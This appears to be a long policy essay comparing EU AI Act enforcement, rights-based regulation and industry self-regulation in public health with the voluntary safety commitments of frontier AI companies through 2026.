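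The provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by having people try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Most of these would injure people who could not be identified in advance.

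The Act states these duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how to fulfil them. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and campaign groups. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the safety chapter must write a safety framework that states which risks it will accept. Before releasing a model, it must record its tests and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable, and it must usually involve independent outside evaluators. It must report a major disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, within five.

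More than two dozen companies had signed the Code by early August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and the leading Chinese developers did not sign either. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still show that it complies with the Act in some other way, and can expect more scrutiny, as Euronews (2025) reported.

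Individuals have much less say over these models than over high-risk systems. The public complaints tool does not cover the duties of model providers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Only a company that builds its own system on a model has a formal right to complain about a breach of those duties. Someone who works with a provider can send the Commission's AI Office an anonymous tip, but a citizen who fears that a model could help terrorists has no dedicated channel. The table shows that fewer people have a formal right to complain under the part of the Act that covers the most serious dangers.

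| Part of the Act | Applies from | Maximum fine (the higher figure) | Who has a formal right to complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2025; two more from December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Anyone |
| High-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | €15 million or 3% | Anyone |
| General-purpose models | August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% | Companies that build on the model |

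### Enforcement since August 2026

The model rules carried no penalties for their first year. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce them through the AI Office. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk, and impose fines. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

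The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the Office's approach until then as very cooperative. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, after hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

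Some requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or joined informal talks with the Office (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes both groups). A provider must answer and can be fined for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model, order changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

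This is command regulation but not approval regulation. Under equivalent rules, a drug company would have to run trials and keep the results ready for inspection, but could start selling without waiting for a regulator's decision. The Commission must then find any fault. Its procedure gives a company more protection than Anthropic had under the American order of June 2026, but may be too slow for a danger that develops within hours.

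One technology executive quoted by Help Net Security expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a business more than a fine. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their safety incidents. That month three policy groups and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders, urging them to use the full range of powers. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they warned that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims.

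The Commission acted on the new bans at once. On 2 December it asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, off their services. It used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because these tools depend on app stores and social networks to reach a large audience.

### Whether European rights are really risk management

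In *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, the legal scholars Mei and Sag (2025) reject the common description of EU law as rights-driven. They mainly criticize Anu Bradford's version of it, which they regard as the academic orthodoxy. They argue that the EU uses the language of rights to justify rules whose real purpose is to manage risk and keep a union of many states stable. They attribute this to Europe's history of conflict between states and its need to hold a common market together. After comparing European and American law on privacy, cybersecurity, health care, employment and misinformation, they conclude that Europe is mainly concerned with stability and the United States with adaptability to the market.

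The AI Act grades its duties by risk, and officials do most of the enforcement. Its main legal basis is the EU's power to build a single market. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the duties on providers of high-risk systems mainly serve that market, by letting AI products circulate freely under one set of rules. The paper argues that the rights assessment instead sets a minimum that national authorities can exceed.

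A rule can give people a right even if it also serves stability. Jonathan Mann defended the rights of people with HIV partly because he thought protecting them would slow the epidemic, and a patient could refuse an HIV test whatever the official motive was. It is therefore better to classify a rule by what a person can enforce. By that standard, the AI Act's bans are substantially rights-based, its rules on high-risk systems are partly rights-based and partly command, and its chapter on frontier models is command with a voluntary code attached.

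Mei and Sag object to the assumption that any country that cares about rights should copy Europe's rules, because calling a law "rights-based" does not show that it works. They do not claim that the American approach is better. Their warning to other legislatures is fair, especially as the EU itself has postponed the duties that would most help people subject to algorithmic decisions.

The philosopher Mathias Risse takes European intentions more seriously, but argues in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* that no major power meets all three conditions for AI regulation to serve human rights. A government must be able to enforce rules on the main developers, have a large share of frontier development within its jurisdiction, and have a commitment to rights that restrains both the state and the market. China has strong companies and enforcement, but its data laws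 yield to the Communist Party's idea of national security. The United States has most of the leading laboratories but weak federal rules. The EU has the most serious commitment to rights, but American and Chinese companies build most of the models. Risse also criticises Europe for the surveillance that the AI Act still permits in policing and migration control.

Risse may overstate the need for technological power. The EU can fine a Californian company or shut it out of a large market without having a frontier laboratory of its own, just as a country with no drug industry can refuse to admit a medicine. Technological power matters more when an AI system can cause harm in Europe without being sold there. An AI agent running on American servers can break into a European hospital's computers even if nobody in Europe is allowed to buy it. The Act's duties apply mainly to models on the EU market,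 so they may not cover a system that a foreign company keeps for its own experiments.

### Individual rights and collective catastrophe

Rights usually protect identifiable people from identifiable wrongs. If a model could help someone release an engineered virus, nobody can say beforehand who would die, so nobody has a stronger claim than anyone else to stop the model's release. After an attack, the developer could not compensate millions of families, and many of the people entitled to sue would be dead.

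This is harder when the harm is uncertain. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights can be and still count as a violation. If any chance counts, nobody may drive a car, but if only actual harm counts, a company may put everyone's life at risk until the harm occurs. Any answer in between requires estimating the risk and judging how much is tolerable, which is a regulator's job. Individuals can't settle it by consent either, since one person's refusal would bind everyone else.

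Defenders of rights reply that states have a duty to protect people's lives, as well as not to kill them. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against the 46 members of the Council of Europe, applied this duty in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). In 1993, methane exploded at a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people in the slum below. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas almost two years earlier, but officials had not acted effectively. The court found that Turkey had violated the right to life. It held that a state must have rules for dangerous activities, including their licensing and supervision, and must inform the public of the risks.

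The same reasoning could apply to a data centre. A government that knew a model could help make biological weapons, but left the model's safety entirely to the developer, could face a similar complaint. The right would be the reason to regulate, and citizens could use it to hold the government to that duty, but the government would regulate by command. Similarly, in South Africa's nevirapine case, the judges ordered the government to act and left most of the method to officials.

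The court has also begun to adapt its rules on standing to harms that affect everyone. In April 2024 it ruled that Switzerland had breached the right to private and family life by doing too little about climate change. It rejected the complaints of four women because climate change did not affect them severely enough as individuals, but accepted the complaint of an association of more than 2,000 older women. A similar association could in principle bring a case about AI.

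The duty to protect life gives governments a good reason to regulate frontier AI, but it gives them little guidance on how much danger is too much. The court found against Turkey because experts had described a specific danger at a specific place, whereas scientists still disagree about how likely the worst AI disasters are. The court would probably leave governments wide discretion over how to respond, and it usually rules years after the event. It also has no authority over the United States or China. A government that restricted people's liberty to protect life would still have to show that its measures were necessary and proportionate, as the Siracusa Principles require.

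### The Council of Europe, Brazil and the US Blueprint

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has written its own AI treaty. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, Britain and the United States signed on the first day. Governments that join must assess the risks of AI to human rights, make sure people can challenge harmful uses, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

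The negotiators left important gaps in the treaty to attract countries outside Europe. Governments must apply it to their own use of AI, but they can choose whether to apply its duties directly to private companies or deal with the risks in other ways. They may also exempt activities that protect national security. At the end of 2025 the treaty was not in force, because it had not received the five ratifications it needs.

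Brazil's main AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, is closer to the EU Act. It would ban some uses outright and require extra safeguards for high-risk systems. It gives individuals more prominence than the EU Act does, with an early chapter listing the rights of people affected by AI. They would have the right to know when they are dealing with AI. If a high-risk system influenced a decision about them, they could also ask for an explanation, contest the result and seek human review. Companies could be fined up to 50 million reais or 2 per cent of turnover for each breach. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies had not voted on it by the end of 2025.

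In the United States, the Biden White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. Under its five principles, systems should be safe and effective, algorithms should not discriminate, and people should have control over their data, know when an automated system is making a decision about them, and be able to reach a human instead. The Blueprint, now archived, resembled a rights-based law in its content, but nobody could sue under it and no agency could fine a company for ignoring it. Biden's 2023 executive order told federal agencies to consider how AI affected civil rights, which gave similar ideas some official weight until President Trump revoked it. Americans still have older protections, such as the federal laws against discrimination in hiring and lending, which apply whether a person or a program makes the decision.

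## Voluntary agreements in public health: tobacco, food and gene research

Laws take time to pass, and industries that expect to lose money from them will try to stop them. Supporters of voluntary agreements argue that a promise companies will keep now protects more people than a law that may never pass. In 2011 Britain's health secretary, Andrew Lansley, launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal, under which food and drink companies chose which pledges to sign. He promised "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation". According to *Comparative institutional analysis for public health*, he also argued that businesses could reach people in ways other organisations could not.

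Companies also know their products better than officials do. A baker knows how much salt can be cut from a loaf before the dough becomes hard to handle, but has little reason to help an official who is drafting a ban. A company that helped set a target may try to meet it instead of looking for loopholes.

In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, from the Tuck School of Business, the business scholar Andrew King points out that for some problems, such as pollution that crosses borders, no government has authority over everyone involved. He describes how fishermen at Port Lincoln, in South Australia, agreed to catch fewer lobsters. More lobsters survived to breed, and the fishermen earned more for less work. Unlike these fishermen, who gained from their own restraint, a company that protects the public often bears the cost itself.

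### The tobacco industry's promises

In late 1953 newspapers reported that cigarette tar had caused tumours in mice. The heads of the largest American tobacco companies met in New York and hired John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer. They also called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration" and promised to pay for research and cooperate with public health officials.

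The tobacco companies did pay for research, through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* attributes this to Hill, who had persuaded the executives that they could create more doubt by funding science than by avoiding it.

The companies made a more specific promise in April 1964, three months after the US surgeon general reported that smoking caused lung cancer. Their Cigarette Advertising Code banned advertising aimed at people under 21, unproven health claims, and models who looked younger than 25. Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, could fine a company up to $100,000 for a breach, though no public record shows that he ever did. The rules were also easy to satisfy. For example, the Marlboro cowboy appealed to teenagers but met the rule on models' ages because he was a grown man. In 1965 Congress required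 a mild warning on cigarette packets, but barred the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, from requiring one in advertisements until 1969.

Lawsuits later forced the companies to release their internal documents. Researchers published the first studies of them in 1995, and settlements in 1998 made many more public, as *Tobacco Company Efforts* explains. In a 1969 memo, a Brown & Williamson executive wrote that "doubt is our product". *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document prepared for a large company based in Britain. The document showed that tobacco companies knew their voluntary agreements on labelling and marketing were ineffective. They promoted the agreements to prevent binding rules and to gain credibility with governments. British children still saw a great deal of tobacco marketing after the industry agreed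 to restrict it.

The US Department of Justice sued the major tobacco companies in 1999 under an anti-racketeering law. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades. She ordered them to publish corrections about the harms of smoking, its addictiveness, "light" cigarettes, second-hand smoke, and how they had designed cigarettes to deliver more nicotine. An appeals court had already barred the government from claiming the companies' past profits. After further appeals, the corrections first appeared on television and in newspapers in November 2017, according to *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*.

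Many governments have replaced the tobacco industry's promises with law. The United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971, and gave the FDA power to regulate tobacco products in 2009. Britain banned most tobacco advertising from 2003. A World Health Organization treaty, in force since 2005, requires its parties to ban or restrict tobacco advertising and to protect their health policies from the industry's interests.

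### Britain's salt targets

Most of the salt that British people eat is already in their food when they buy it, so they cannot easily avoid it. In 1996 the government rejected advice to reduce salt, apparently because food companies objected. According to *Multisectoral action to address noncommunicable diseases*, 22 experts on salt and blood pressure responded by forming a campaign group, Consensus Action on Salt and Health. The group helped persuade the Food Standards Agency, a government body, to begin a voluntary programme in 2003.

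The agency aimed to reduce average salt intake from 9.5 grams a day to 6. According to *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and "Regulatory Scaffolding"*, it set separate targets for about 85 types of food and lowered them over time. Researchers checked progress by collecting 24 hours of urine from a sample of adults. The body excretes most of the salt it takes in, so they could estimate intake without relying on company claims or people's memory of what they ate.

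Average salt intake fell to 8.6 grams in 2008, according to *Systematic Review on International Salt Reduction Policy in Restaurants*, and to about 8.1 grams in 2011. Manufacturers were responsible for most of the improvement. *Contribution of reformulation, product renewal, and changes in consumer behavior* used food diaries from 2008–09 and 2016–17 to separate the effect of new recipes from that of different food choices. New recipes cut sodium by 12 milligrams per 100 grams of food, and different choices cut it by 1.6. Rich and poor people benefited about equally, because nobody had to read a label or change their habits.

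The targets were easier to accept because people hardly notice if the salt in their bread falls a little each year, and because no company had to move far ahead of its rivals. The agency was also independent of the industry and could publicly advise ministers to legislate.

Britain never reached 6 grams, and it lost some of the progress it had made. Bandy, Amies-Cull and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Potential Impact of the 2024 UK Salt Reduction Targets*, put the fall in intake between 2000 and 2018 at only 1.0 gram a day. Australia began a similar voluntary programme in 2009, but *Dietary Salt Intake and Discretionary Salt Use in Two General Population Samples* found no significant fall between 2011 and 2014. Australian manufacturers had changed their recipes slowly, and there was no public campaign about salt. But three years is a short test, since Britain took more than seven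 to show a significant fall.

### The Responsibility Deal

Lansley's Responsibility Deal took over the salt programme in 2011 and gave food companies more freedom to set and monitor their own targets. It also covered alcohol, exercise and health at work. By 2015 it had 776 partners, who faced no penalty for breaking a pledge.

*The Public Health Responsibility Deal* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2018) combined the results of an independent evaluation. Sixteen of the 21 people on the Deal's main committee represented large companies or industry bodies. Six health organisations, including the British Medical Association, refused to sign the alcohol pledges. They objected to the industry's conflicts of interest, the weakness of the measures and the lack of a clear way to enforce them, according to *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England*.

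The evaluators also compared the partners' plans and progress reports with what was already under way, to estimate how many actions the Deal had prompted. They found that it might have prompted 26 per cent of the actions on food, 15 per cent of those on exercise, 11 per cent on alcohol and 7 per cent on health at work. One business participant estimated that 99 per cent of pledges would be "what people are doing, anyway". The evaluators' percentages are rough, because companies reported inconsistently and many pledges had no numerical measure.

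Partners also preferred pledges to inform customers, which rarely change what people buy, to effective measures such as marketing limits and higher prices. Some food companies said they would rather have regulation, because a rival that stayed out of the Deal could enjoy its benefits without the costs. Knai and colleagues observe that the Deal may still have succeeded from a business point of view, since it let companies influence policy and in some cases delay regulation.

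*Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal* (Laverty, Kypridemos and colleagues, 2019) compared trends in salt intake before and after 2011 to estimate the Deal's effect on health. Men's daily intake had been falling by about 0.20 grams each year and women's by 0.12, but the rates then slowed to 0.11 and 0.07. Using a simulated population, the researchers projected that this slowdown would lead to about 26,000 extra cases of cardiovascular disease and 3,800 of stomach cancer from 2019 to 2025 if the Deal continued unchanged. The middle half of their simulations gave between 20,000 and 31,000 extra cardiovascular cases.

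The projection assumes that salt intake would have kept falling at the old rate, which is doubtful because companies had probably made the easiest cuts first. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which supplies scientists' comments to British journalists, questioned the link between salt and stomach cancer and said that many people dislike unsalted food. It is easier to show that the decline slowed than to show why.

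Britain's salt targets expired at the end of 2017, and by mid-2019 it had no active salt strategy, according to NutraIngredients' *Failure of industry-led salt reduction policy led to increased CVD deaths* (2019). Belgium, Greece, Portugal and several other European countries had compulsory limits on salt in bread. Britain later set new targets for 108 types of food, to be met by 2024, but kept them voluntary.

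### The sugar levy of 2018

Britain soon tried a voluntary and a compulsory policy on sugar at the same time. In 2016 the government asked food companies to cut the sugar in products such as biscuits, cereals and chocolate by 20 per cent by 2020. It also announced a levy on soft drinks, which took effect in April 2018. Manufacturers and importers pay nothing on drinks with less than 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres. The original rates were 18 pence a litre on drinks with 5 to 8 grams and 24 pence on sweeter ones. Companies can still sell sugary drinks, but they can reduce or avoid the levy by changing the recipe.

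*Outcomes of sugar reduction policies* (Hashem, Burt and colleagues, 2024) compared results between 2015 and 2020. Total sugar sold in soft drinks fell by 34.3 per cent. In foods covered by the voluntary programme, average sugar content fell by 3.5 per cent, but total sugar sales rose by 7.1 per cent because people bought more of these foods.

Drinks companies made most of their recipe changes before they owed any tax. *Labelling changes in response to a tax on sugar-sweetened beverages* found that the share of sampled fizzy drinks containing at least 8 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres fell from 71 per cent in 2014 to 18 per cent in 2018. Before the levy was announced, only two supermarkets, Tesco and ASDA, had publicly planned gradual cuts. The volume of soft drinks sold rose by 21.3 per cent as customers moved to versions with less sugar, although the industry had feared that the levy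 would hurt sales.

The comparison between the two policies is imperfect because a drinks company can replace sugar with a sweetener, while a biscuit needs sugar for its bulk and texture. But even among companies making similar foods within the voluntary programme, the gap between the best and worst in each category averaged 18 percentage points, which means many could have done more. Some companies sold a version with 30 per cent less sugar beside the original, which lowered their average without changing their best-known product.

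Hashem and colleagues cite research suggesting that the levy prevented more than 5,000 cases of obesity among girls aged 10 and 11. The levy may also have reduced hospital tooth extractions among young people by about 12 per cent. But companies now use more artificial sweeteners, which the WHO advises against for weight control.

### Asilomar and the gene-research guidelines

Scientists have also restrained their own work. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University and several colleagues worried that bacteria carrying genes for cancer or antibiotic resistance might escape from a city laboratory. In July 1974 they published a letter in leading journals asking researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments until scientists had assessed the dangers, and as far as anyone knows, laboratories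 complied.

An earlier attempt at voluntary restraint had failed. Aidinoff and Kaiser recount in *We've Been Here Before* that the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in 1939 not to publish new findings on nuclear fission because they might help Germany build a bomb. Some refused, and he could not compel them. When American papers on fission later became scarce, Soviet physicists inferred that the subject had military value.

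Berg's group organised a meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. The participants, almost all life scientists, recommended extending the pause for a time and matching the precautions to the risk of each experiment. Researchers could do the safest work on an ordinary laboratory bench, while riskier work would need sealed rooms or bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside the laboratory.

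In June 1976 the US government issued guidelines based largely on these recommendations. Researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, had to follow them as a condition of their funding. Scientists' voluntary restraint thus became an obligation without a new law. Martin Cline, a Californian doctor, lost federal grants in 1981 after he gave recombinant DNA to two patients abroad without the required approval.

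The NIH guidelines were a condition of funding, so they did not bind companies that used their own money. Genentech, one of the first biotechnology firms, had opened two months before the guidelines appeared. Members of Congress proposed bills to cover private laboratories, but none passed, and the NIH invited companies to comply voluntarily instead. Funded scientists also faced competitive pressure to break the rules. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a type of carrier DNA before the NIH had approved it.

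Some cities wrote their own rules. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, a board of residents questioned scientists at public meetings twice a week in the autumn of 1976. In February 1977, the city passed a binding ordinance that applied citywide and required site inspections, which the NIH did not require. Biotechnology companies still came to Cambridge in large numbers, which Aidinoff and Kaiser attribute to the clear rules and the trust that the public debate had created.

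The accidents that Berg feared never happened, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines as evidence of safety accumulated, so Asilomar can't be credited with preventing a disaster. It does show that specialists can agree to pause when the pause is short, few people need to consent and hardly anyone has a product to sell yet.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry offers a more precise test, because American law requires factories to report their emissions of toxic chemicals. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Five years later the main American trade association created Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

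The programme included more than 100 management practices but did not set how much pollution a company had to prevent. A company could meet the waste-reduction requirement by using less office paper. Members assessed themselves. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled nobody for failing to comply.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox studied 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous ones counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each factory's emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. This let them compare a company's performance with that of similar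 companies, whether or not they belonged to the programme.

Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began and improved more slowly afterwards. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test had limited power because few companies joined or left during the study. The study found no sign that membership reduced pollution, but it didn't firmly establish that membership made pollution worse. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a trade association could easily have claimed success by leaving out the comparison with non-members.

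Responsible Care seems to have done better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, examined 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership reduced accidents by about two-thirds. A likely explanation is that an explosion destroys a company's own plant and injures its own workers, while routine pollution mostly harms other people.

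By 2002 the industry had tightened the programme, replacing the old codes and adding a compulsory security scheme with outside checks, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote that such changes appeared to have helped. But Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that compulsory outside certification, introduced in 2005, had no discernible average effect on emissions (*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*).

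### Conditions for voluntary agreements to work

A voluntary agreement needs a target that outsiders can measure. The salt programme specified how much salt each type of food should contain, whereas Responsible Care left companies to choose their own goals. The target must also match the result the agreement is meant to achieve. The sugar programme had a clear numerical target and annual government reports, but companies could lower the average sugar content of their products while selling more sugar overall.

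Someone outside the industry must then check the results. Anyone can buy a loaf of bread and test its salt, but outsiders usually need a company's cooperation to check a promise about how it tests its AI models. The certification results suggest that checking is not enough. An auditor who confirms that a company follows its procedures may learn little about whether they reduce harm.

Companies also need to believe that a broken promise will lead to something worse. American nuclear power companies set up their own inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. King and Lenox report that it twice passed its findings about a member to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. This fits the theory of escalating penalties, in which regulators start with persuasion and keep heavier sanctions in reserve. Ministers had said they would consider other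 measures if companies made too little progress on sugar, but no levy on food followed. Tobacco companies used their promises to weaken the threat of legislation, so a government that accepts a promise has to stay ready to legislate.

The remaining condition is whether keeping the promise reduces a company's sales. A food company can remove some salt from its bread and still sell the same number of loaves, particularly if its rivals do the same. The surest way for a tobacco company to protect its customers' health was to sell fewer cigarettes, which it was unlikely to do under any voluntary code.

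## Voluntary commitments by frontier AI companies

Keeping a safety promise costs an AI company more than using a little less salt in bread costs a baker, but it doesn't threaten the whole business, as keeping health promises did for tobacco companies. Business customers want models that don't leak their data or break into computers, so some safety work pays for itself. Delaying a model's release for more testing still loses sales. Even so, governments have relied mostly on promises since 2023, and the United States chose this approach again in September 2026.

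### The case for promises

Supporters of voluntary commitments argue that AI changes too fast for legislators to write good rules for it. A law passed in 2023 would probably have relied on a threshold for training computation, which has since become less reliable. A company can revise its testing plan in weeks. Researchers also disagree about which tests predict real danger, so a law that named particular tests might commit every company to the wrong ones.

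Badly chosen rules would hurt small companies most because, unlike Google, they can't afford a large compliance department. Such rules could therefore protect the biggest developers from competition without making their models any safer.

The Trump administration worries most about losing its lead to China. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the president's AI task force, believes that "the risk of not being first is high" (Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*). He reasons that falling behind would expose Americans to dangers from their adversaries that leading would help them deal with. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wants the AI laboratories to take responsibility and find the solutions themselves (The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*).

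Clayton also thinks existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can deal with harms from AI. In an interview reported in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he compared AI to aviation, where the United States promoted the industry and safety together. The comparison also supports his opponents' case, because an airliner can't carry passengers in the United States until a federal agency has certified its design.

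### The White House and Seoul commitments

On 21 July 2023 President Biden announced promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they agreed to:

- test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking;
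- share information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with governments, researchers and each other;
- protect unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal staff;
- help outsiders find and report security flaws;
- develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated content;
- publish reports on their systems' capabilities, limits and appropriate uses;
- give priority to research on bias, privacy and other risks to society;
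- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Outsiders could check whether companies kept only some of these promises. Anyone can look up whether a company has published a report on its latest model, but the promise to invest in security does not specify an amount. The companies also promised to build AI for medicine, which they wanted to do anyway, much as British food companies had signed pledges to do what they were already doing. In the full agreement, the promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024, when Apple signed.

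In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included Samsung, the French developer Mistral and China's Zhipu, as well as the large American companies. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set limits on the severe risks the company would tolerate and explain how it would test for them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below those limits.

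This went much further than the 2023 promises, because it committed companies to stopping in some circumstances. But each company set its own limit.

Anthropic published the first plan of this kind in September 2023. Under such a plan, the company picks a dangerous capability, such as giving someone with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon, and tests each new model for it. If the model has the capability, the company must add particular safeguards before release, such as filters on the model's answers and stronger protection against theft. Anthropic added such safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model had the capability.

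### Studies of whether companies kept their promises

Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments that companies made to the White House into a detailed scoring scheme, then scored the 16 signatories using only what each had made public. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A company that scored zero may have good defences that it prefers not to describe, but the public can't tell whether it kept its promise.

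Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) used 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries to score the 12 safety frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that copied the best practice from every framework would have scored only 52 per cent. Most companies did not quantify the risk they would accept or specify what capability would make them pause development. The scores measure the quality of the written plans, not whether companies followed them.

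The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that has called for a pause in AI development, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on their practices as well as their written policies. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers all received a D or D-. No company scored above a D for its plans to control systems more capable than people. The grades depend partly on the panel's judgement, and the institute that chose the questions has strong views on the subject.

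Some lapses were obvious without scoring. xAI had only a draft framework ready for the Paris summit. It promised a final version within three months but delivered it about three months late. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Sixty British politicians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which the company denied. Neither company faced a penalty.

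### Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause

A company can also change a promise before it has to keep it. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic made a larger change with version 3.0 of its policy, in force from 24 February 2026. The original policy committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It instead promised to publish its safety goals, in documents called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and regular reports on the risks of its models.

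Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe. Supporters of command regulation see the same problem but conclude that the law should bind every developer at once. If the argument justifies a company in dropping its own promise, it excuses every developer that isn't clearly ahead, so at most one company would have to stop at any time. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic promised in Seoul. The company made its original pledge when its models were far from the dangerous thresholds, and withdrew it after one of them came close enough to need stricter safeguards.

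### The American review framework of 2026

On his first day in office, President Trump revoked the reporting duty Biden had imposed. By spring 2026, however, Anthropic's Mythos model had shown that AI could find serious flaws in widely used software, and officials wanted to see such models early. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release.

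The order invites developers to give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Those partners then receive early access, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. The White House postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May because of concerns about American competitiveness, and Trump later signed the 30-day version in private (Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

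The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government secrets, runs classified tests of how well models can hack. The NSA's director decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

Officials presented the detailed framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on 4 August, and those present agreed to it. The administration doesn't plan to publish it. Outsiders know about it largely through people familiar with the discussions, as Nolan reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The framework reportedly covers closed-source models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national-security risk. Nolan's source said that officials had not clearly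 defined either condition.

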